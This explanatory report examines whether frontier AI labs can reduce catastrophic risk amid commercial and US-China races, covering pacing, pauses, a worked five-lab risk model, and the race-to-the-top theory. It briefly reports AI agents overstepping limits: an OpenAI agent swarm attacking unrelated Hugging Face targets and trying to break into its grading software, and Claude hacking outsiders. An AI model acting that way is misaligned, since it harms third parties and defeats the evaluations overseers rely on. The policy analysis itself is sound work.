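# Whether frontier AI labs can change safety outcomes while companies and states race

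## The companies, the two races and what counts as a change in outcomes

Modern AI systems are large neural networks, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text, code and other data using many thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can afford to train the largest ones. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier labs. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The labs compete for customers, staff and investors, and the governments of the United States and China compete over the same technology. Race dynamics is the usual name for the resulting pressure on each competitor to move faster or accept more risk because others may get ahead.

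Some of the companies think their own products could do enormous harm. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. People disagree about whether any one company can do much about such risks while the others carry on. Some hold that competition leaves a single lab almost no room to act. Others answer that a lab's choices still shape its own models, its rivals' practices and the law.

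### The labs in late 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) gives a short list of American companies: three that began as model builders (OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which many people still call xAI) and several technology giants that came to AI later, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul sees the contest at the very top as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

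Others narrow the field to two companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard, put Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level, with annualised revenue of $81 billion and roughly $70 billion respectively, and valuations of about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", where a down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than earlier investors paid. The order may well change again, but the speed of growth is a steadier fact. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). A delay of a few months is expensive for a company growing that fast.

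The list of Chinese companies is longer. Gul describes dozens with competitive models, from start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to far larger firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei, and says they compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while American frontier labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Wang also thinks both governments make things harder for Chinese labs, since Washington restricts the chips they can import and Beijing wants them to buy domestic ones.

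### A race between companies and a race between states

There is more than one AI race. In the commercial race, companies compete for revenue, talent and capital. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unencumbered companies chasing market share and investors' cash, and considers this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Chinese labs also compete commercially with one another at home.

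In the strategic race, states compete for economic and military advantage. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of managing shared dangers with China while the two countries compete for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a direct channel for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At their next meeting, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

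Not everyone accepts that the states are running one race, or any race. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is and complain that preoccupation with who is winning keeps people from asking more basic questions. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. These doubts also matter for the companies, because a lab that gives China as its reason for not slowing down is relying on a particular view of what China is racing towards.

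A good reason for haste in the race between companies may be no reason for haste in the race between states, and the reverse is also true. Arguments can easily confuse the two and mislead. If Anthropic holds a model back for a month and OpenAI does not, Anthropic may lose customers, but the American position against China hardly changes. If every American lab holds back for the same month, their commercial ranking stays the same, but the national lead shrinks. The two races do affect each other. A government anxious about its lead hesitates to regulate, and companies know this. For example, in May 2026, in the week of a Trump visit to China, Anthropic published an argument for stricter export controls as a way to strengthen American leadership, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

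### Which outcomes, and how much change

"Safety outcomes" here covers three kinds of harm. Misuse means that a person or group uses a model to carry out an attack, for instance on computer networks or with a biological weapon. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that a capable model could stand in for the skilled staff and costly laboratories that small groups lack. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer effectively oversee them, correct them or shut them down.

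Some accidents happen during testing, before any customer has used the model. In the leading example, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their assignment and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei treats the incident as a near miss in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. This forecast comes from the chief executive of OpenAI's closest competitor, but he also admits to milder incidents of the same kind at his own company, Anthropic. Accidents like these limit what a company can achieve by keeping a model off the market,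 because they happen before release.

"Materially" also needs a definition. A company can make its own product much safer and leave the world about as dangerous as before. If it withholds a model that is good at hacking, and a rival sells an equally good one four weeks later, the world has gained four weeks, which may be useful. The right measure is the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened to total risk and what would have happened had the company acted otherwise. By this measure, a company also deserves credit for effects outside its own products, such as when a competitor copies its safety technique.

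Anthropic's defenders and critics both apply this test to the company's existence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the founding idea was to bring overall risk below what it would be in a world without Anthropic, and judges that the record supports the strategy. Zarkesh (2026) recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* leaving the company partly after losing confidence that the world was better off for having it. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic, calls the strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so part of this disagreement will never be resolved. It is easier to answer narrower questions, such as what changed because a company delayed a particular release or published a particular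 method.

### Three channels

A company can affect total risk through its own models, through its rivals' behaviour, and through the time and rules available to everyone.

A lab controls its own models. It decides how to safeguard them against misuse, how carefully to train them and whether to hold one back. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Most frontier labs set out how they intend to make such decisions in a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These written policies state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards follow if it finds them.

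Rivals may copy a careful company because its methods work, or because recruits and customers start asking for the same. They may also respond to a competitor's speed by hurrying. Amodei concedes that a company in front can pull others more strongly towards better practice, but also accelerates the field by being there. A company can also join others in a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law compels it to keep. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules.

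Everyone shares the time available to prepare and the rules that apply. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current capability. In May 2026, Axios cited a US Commerce Department analysis that put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A company can use part of its lead for safety work, or it can keep advancing capabilities and shorten the time everyone has to prepare. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In Amodei's version, companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

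OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, an Illinois bill to require safety reports from AI labs. Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued that if enough large states passed similar laws, they would amount to a national standard. In June 2026 Amodei went further and asked for binding regulation modeled on aviation's, with mandatory technical testing. A law applies even to companies that would never have made a voluntary commitment, but lobbying can weaken it. Axios described rival political funds aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI spending millions on candidates.

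### A made-up example with five labs

An example with invented numbers makes the channels easier to compare. Suppose five labs each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. Each lab avoids catastrophe with probability 0.96, so all five do with probability 0.96⁵, or about 0.815. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 18.5%.

| What changes | Calculation | Total risk |
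|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.96⁵ | 18.5% |
| One lab removes its own risk entirely | 1 − 0.96⁴ | 15.1% |
| One lab stays at 4% but gets its four rivals down to 3% | 1 − 0.96 × 0.97⁴ | 15.0% |
| One lab removes its own risk but provokes its four rivals up to 5% | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| All five labs halve their risk to 2% | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |

A lab that achieves perfect safety lowers the total risk by 3.4 percentage points. That reduction would matter a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe, but it is less than a fifth of the total. The lab could achieve as much by keeping its own risk at 4% and persuading four rivals to cut theirs by one point each. It could also lose the entire gain by scaring those rivals into adding a point each. This is why influence on rivals is central to the dispute. The table doesn't show how hard that influence is to get, though, and a lab has very little control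 over its rivals' risk, even though it has a good deal over its own.

The same calculation applies to the dispute over Anthropic's existence, and the result depends heavily on who, if anyone, would have taken its place. In this imaginary world, the total risk is 15.1% if the fifth lab is never founded or carries no risk. A lab that carries some risk therefore raises the total unless it makes the others safer. At 2%, half the usual level, it breaks even only if it brings each of its four rivals down to about 3.5%. But if another company with the usual 4% would otherwise have existed, the 2% lab lowers the total from 18.5% to 16.8% without influencing anyone.

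Real labs' risks are not independent, and the ways they depend on each other can change the result in different directions. Labs use similar training methods, so they may share the same hidden flaws. Shared flaws reduce the benefit of one lab making only itself safe and increase the benefit of publishing a fix that others can adopt. In the extreme case, whatever triggers a catastrophe at one lab triggers it at all five. Total risk is then only 4%, but it stays at 4% if one lab makes itself perfectly safe, because the other four still fail. A fix that all five adopt can bring it down to zero.

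Misuse breaks the assumption in another way, because attackers can choose which model to use. If one company's safeguards stop them, they can try another company, or download an open-weight model if one is good enough for their purpose. One lab's precautions may then move an attack elsewhere without preventing it. However, Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, one lab's good work also lowers the risk from its rivals' models.

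The number of labs isn't fixed either. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Gul. A sixth lab at 4% would raise the total in the example to 21.7%, an increase nearly as large as the reduction from making one of the original five labs perfectly safe.

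The 4% is the most artificial part. In formal models of racing, each competitor instead chooses how cautious to be in response to the others. Brundage observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similarly each reserved the right in their policies to relax their safeguards if others did, so a lapse at one lab could give another a written justification for its own.

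## The view that competition leaves one company little room

Many people in the industry doubt that a single company can do much about dangerous AI by holding back. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" among AI developers, the belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will.

1. Safety costs a developer time or money. Tests delay releases, and researchers who study hazards are not improving the product.
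2. A rival that skips those costs gets ahead.
3. Customers, investors and staff move to whoever is ahead.
4. A company that falls behind loses its influence over rivals and over the rules.
5. Therefore one company's restraint changes who builds dangerous AI, and not whether anyone builds it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises. A company that declined to build something could lose its customers and influence and still keep it from being built, provided nobody else was able and willing to build it. So the argument also depends on a rival that is close behind and won't slow down in response. Suppose the leading lab could release a dangerous model in January and the runner-up could release an equal one in April. If the leader waits until December, the runner-up still releases in April, so the leader's eleven-month wait delays the danger by only three months. If the runner-up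 waits instead, there is no delay, because the leader releases in January anyway. On this view, only the leading company has any room to act, and that room is limited to the length of its lead.

Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. AI stocks fell after the two companies' chief executives called for a slower pace, but Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. Martin thinks the two companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both held back, but each gains by pressing on, whatever the other does.

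### The version with China in it

David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, makes a similar argument about countries. In a television interview reported by the newsletter Briefs, he put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and said "every month counts". He warned that the country could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that reviews new drugs before Americans can buy them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks objected in June 2026 to limits on access to the most advanced American models, saying of Trump's pro-innovation strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Sacks does accept some safeguards. After the Chinese lab Moonshot announced a strong new model, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he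 wants "permissionless innovation" with targeted responses to particular risks.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause in 2023 because he thought only China would benefit, according to Fortune (2023). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about attackers in general, saying that a pause would erode defenders' technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up.

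Sacks, though, is arguing against rules for the whole American industry. One company's pause barely shortens the national lead over China, so the argument about China matters only when all the American labs might slow down together, by agreement or by law. That is the obvious remedy if domestic rivals make it futile for one lab to slow down alone, but Sacks argues that China would then catch up.

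In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". But he argued that democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, under laws that bind all their own companies.

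Shortly before he published the essay, Amodei discussed the same question in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years before AI matches human abilities to his own of one or two, and asked why they couldn't slow down to that timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He added that without chip sales to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was "very confident" they could work that out.

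This is a big concession, because the numbered premises describe commercial competition, which Amodei treats as the solvable part. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Hassabis went further on another panel, saying he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Neither man offered to go first. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outran safety research, and that one executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to pace itself.

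### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

The case people cite most often is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a chatbot that ran on its language model LaMDA. Two of the researchers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to demonstrate it publicly, but executives said the chatbot fell short of company standards for "safety and fairness", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Digital Trends relayed.

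Google had other motives too. Search Engine Land, drawing on the same newspaper, lists worries about accuracy, missing sources and quarrels with publishers, who would lose traffic if a chatbot summarised their pages. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that the chatbot still had "a lot of issues" and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), the co-founder Sergey Brin says that Google underinvested and was "too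 scared" to bring the technology to people because "chatbots say dumb things". Safety therefore explains only part of Google's delay. The company was also protecting its reputation and its search business, and by Brin's account it didn't take its own invention seriously enough.

Anthropic is the cleaner case, although the evidence is the company's own account, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. The company also said it was careful about demonstrating what its models could do because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

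OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company soon after, in January 2023. Google asked an AI team to prioritize its response to ChatGPT, according to a CNBC report on an internal memo cited by Fortune (2023). On February 6, after what Fortune (2023) called a reported "code red" inside the company, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. In a press report reposted by the blog Kowatek, six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety.

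All this supports the claims that someone else will release the product and that investors reward whoever does. It fits less well with the claim that a company that falls behind loses its influence. By early 2026 Google had recovered so well that OpenAI was the one to declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). Amodei said in Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. The last figure is presumably an annualised rate, since the company took in less than half that amount over the whole year. In September 2026 Martin called Anthropic the world's most valuable AI start-up.

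Google and Anthropic both survived being late. But they recovered by competing hard, and Google could draw on its own chips, data centres and research staff. Anthropic may also have given up a chance to have the first famous chatbot. Two survivors are a biased sample, because a cautious start-up that ran out of money would not be among the examples.

The episode also complicates the idea that no single company matters. OpenAI's decision set off a scramble at Google and drew in a huge investment, even though it should have made little difference if Google would have launched within months anyway. One company can speed up a race far more easily than it can slow one down, because the least cautious competitor determines when a product is released.

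### How 272 specialists rated the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

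One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | about 7% |
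| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | about 12% |

The first estimate for competitive dynamics has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The estimates are averages of the panel members' personal judgements. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some of the panel members had also nominated themselves.

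The fall to 7% suggests that the experts think people can bring the race under control. But that scenario assumes cost-effective efforts by both companies and governments, and the researchers didn't specify which efforts. They also note that a highly rated risk has more room to fall. Their own interpretation is close to the numbered argument: a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society at large. For nearly all the risks, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI as a group highly or primarily responsible, along with governments and regulators. The researchers didn't ask whose actions would be pivotal, so the survey doesn't show whether one company's restraint would matter.

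### Where the premises could fail

The premise that safety is costly is false for some safety work. Anthropic observed in 2023 that techniques for making models more helpful, honest and harmless are often "economically valuable". One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A company that skipped this step would probably have a worse product. Addressing some of Google's worries about LaMDA would probably improve the product too, since customers dislike wrong answers. Other measures do cost money. Amodei writes of companies that have promised to bear "meaningful commercial costs" to stop their models from helping bioterrorists, and a finished model earns nothing from customers while its release is delayed. The argument therefore applies much better to delays and expensive safeguards than to safety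 as a whole.

The view that competition leaves one company little room assumes that leads are small and rivals can catch up quickly, since otherwise one company's restraint would gain a good deal of time. But if catching up is quick, a company that pauses should be able to do it too, so falling behind would not be a disaster. Google did catch up, though it took about three years. Rivals could catch up quickly now and a pause could still be disastrous if small leads later start to grow. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, if a head start of a few months let one lab pull steadily away. Beddoes raised this winner-takes-all possibility in Davos, and Hassabis answered that nobody yet knows whether AI can fully take over the work of improving itself. The stronger that effect turns out to be, the stronger the case that a company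 has little room to pause.

The argument holds even if rivals sometimes copy restraint, as long as they do so too rarely or too late. The events of 2022 are a poor test of this because Anthropic publicly explained its decision about Claude only after ChatGPT was out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed its example. If competitors sometimes match a visible precaution, the runner-up's choices matter as well as the leader's, and the January-and-April calculation understates what both can achieve.

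The appeal to China assumes that China won't slow down if America does. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls this idea "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American haste may help to turn China into the rival used to justify that haste.

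### A convenient argument

A company that wants to keep going has an incentive to believe that stopping would be pointless. Quartz described Amodei as delivering his January warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Matuschak complains in *Anthropic* that the company's 2023 statement never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from acceleration. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

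People also suspect the motives of those who call for slowing down. In 2023 the investor Vinod Khosla said he "80%" suspected that Elon Musk had called for a pause to catch up. A self-serving argument can still be correct, so these suspicions don't refute the argument that competition leaves one company little room. But each lab's excuse depends on a prediction about what the others will do, and the heads of at least two labs have said they would prefer to go slower if everyone did. Some of the competition that each company describes as beyond its control may therefore come from companies that are waiting for one another to slow down.

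Competitive pressure also doesn't excuse a company from supporting rules that would bind its rivals too. Amodei and Sacks both start from the premise that the United States has only a thin lead over China. Amodei concludes that the country should stop selling China chips and regulate its own labs, while Sacks warns that heavy regulation could lose the race.

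## The view that a careful leading company improves the whole field

Amodei accepts that competition can set off a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do or might. But he thinks competition can also push companies to be more careful, and Anthropic's strategy depends on this.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls wondering, years before he co-founded Anthropic, whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and on how societies govern them. Some people instead imagined that the chance was fixed, as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". In his view, a company that chose well could lower the risk from its own models and, if others followed, from theirs too. Amodei calls this second effect the race to the top. A company shows that a responsible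 practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then lead its rivals to adopt it. The term doesn't refer to a sprint to finish safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous kind.

The argument that competition leaves one company little room to be careful depends on customers, investors and staff moving to whichever company is ahead. Amodei's theory requires only that enough of them prefer the more careful company.

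### How rivals come to follow

When a company publishes a safety technique, rivals that would never have funded the research can use the result. Even a rival that doesn't care about safety has reason to adopt the technique if it also improves the product. Universities can publish safety research too, but *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. In September Amodei compared studying alignment in the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Rivals that adopt a published safeguard still bear the cost of running it. If a filter turns away paying customers at Anthropic, it will probably turn them away at OpenAI as well.

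Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This is plausible, because a lab that loses several good candidates for the same reason learns that lacking X hurts its recruiting. Many people in the industry also share the concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal for government help with pacing, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier labs. But Amodei's anecdote names neither a practice nor a company, and a company can become interested in X without adopting it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite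 X just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits value it.

For customers and the media, Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic appears "sometimes". Customers do punish products that fail them. Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *Don't rely on a race to the top* a chief executive announcing on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that same day. But a filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon mainly protects people other than the user, and it is a nuisance to honest biologists. Amodei says in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, that the company's safeguards for biology are so strict that they have become a joke among biologists, and that competitors sometimes point to this when they try to win customers from Anthropic. In this case the market rewards the less careful company, so pressure to protect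 other people would have to come from journalists, staff or the law.

Risk reports can help even if no rival copies them. When a company publishes a detailed analysis of what its models might do, legislators and outside researchers can examine its reasoning and ask other companies for similar analyses. The weakness is that the company writes the analysis itself. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

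Of the five mechanisms, only advocacy for law can compel a company that cares about neither its reputation nor its recruits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic asked for transparency first. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, whereas compulsory disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. Amodei adds that other companies have since accepted positions Anthropic had held for years. A leading company that advocates for a rule can point to its own practice as proof that the rule is workable, and it has money and access to policymakers. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy overall but lists, among the arguments for it, that commercial success helps a company influence policy. Influence can also weaken a law, and in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and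 Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of having circulated a bad draft bill.

### The cost of being in front

A company could use any of these mechanisms from second place. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He had made a stronger claim in October, telling Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in a public reply that the forces are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Anthropic had gone further, commenting after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin criticised the remark, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

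Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has done this by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese labs through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Leading is the better choice for a careful lab only if its extra influence lowers its rivals' risk by more than its speed raises it, and nobody has a good measure of either effect. In the invented example of five labs, suppose the careful lab carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and each of its four rivals would otherwise carry 4%. From second place, it persuades each rival to cut its risk by half a percentage point, and the total risk is about 15.0%. From first place, it has twice the influence and persuades each rival to cut a full point, but its speed makes them hurry, which adds some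 risk back. If hurrying adds 0.2 points per rival, the total is about 14.0%, lower than if the lab had stayed second. If it adds 0.7 points, the total rises to about 15.7%, and the lab would have done more good in second place.

Anthropic's judgement of this trade has shifted. Zarkesh says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024 and so didn't witness the early years, but the company's 2023 statement that it did not want to speed up capabilities is consistent with this account. Each change favoured going faster, perhaps because Anthropic learned how much influence a leader has, as Amodei says he did, or because the company had more to lose each year.

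### Similar arguments elsewhere

OpenAI made part of this argument before Anthropic existed. Its 2018 charter, reproduced in *Mission culture values*, says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Unlike Amodei's theory, the charter also sets a limit on competition. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

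In October 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. He also rejected the idea of one company getting far enough ahead to stop all the others, and said he preferred an international regulator. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman say that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument supports having several strong labs, but it doesn't require any of them to be unusually careful.

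OpenAI has also tried to improve practice without waiting for a law. It now writes "explicit safety cases", arguments that a system will be safe enough, before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, Altman promised to match it (post quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Amodei's theory predicts such a quick response, although a promise is easy to make. Google DeepMind's Hassabis has put more emphasis on common rules, and in July 2026 he called for a standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

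The resemblance between Anthropic and OpenAI is awkward for both because only one company can lead. If two labs each believe they must be at the frontier to do good, they will race each other for the sake of safety, even if both are sincere. A lab has less reason to lead if it thinks its competitors are nearly as careful as it is. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own acceleration harder to justify on safety grounds.

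### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this induces its rivals to do both as well. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, particularly since Amodei admits that the race to the top can work from second place. Anthropic can answer that its rivals were already racing, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back. If Anthropic left the race to superintelligence, it would lose influence and the race would continue. This is a good reply to people who want Anthropic to quit, but it is much weaker support for the claim that Anthropic has to be first. For that claim, Amodei relies mainly on his own experience of how rivals respond.

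The "top" may also be too low. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects, but he calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If controlling a superintelligence requires scientific understanding that nobody has yet, every lab could adopt Anthropic's present methods and still be unsafe. Amodei could reply that a company can raise its standards as it learns and keep pulling others up. He also thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. The disagreement is about whether danger falls steadily as developers take more care. If it does, even a modest race to the top saves lives in expectation. But if danger stays high until someone solves a hard problem, better practice helps mainly by giving researchers time to solve it, and a leader who speeds up the field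 leaves them less time.

Adler argues that competition creates pressure to be safer but can't ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices, which he calls the "adoption problem". Meta, for instance, published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler wants to pair the race to the top with "lifting up the floor" through minimum requirements. He also notes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic never claimed the race to the top was enough by itself. Amodei now asks for binding rules, so the two largely agree. But relying more on law to bring in the stragglers weakens the theory's claim that market-like forces can improve the field.

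Amodei vouches for the record, but he has a large commercial stake in how it is judged. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively. On this view, sincerity makes the conflict of interest worse, because people who are sure of their motives examine them less.

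Anthropic's best answer is to let outsiders check, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have them. He predicts that evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. His objection strongly supports giving evaluators public funding and legal backing, but it is a weaker reason to keep them out in the meantime, since they may still notice things that people outside the company would miss.

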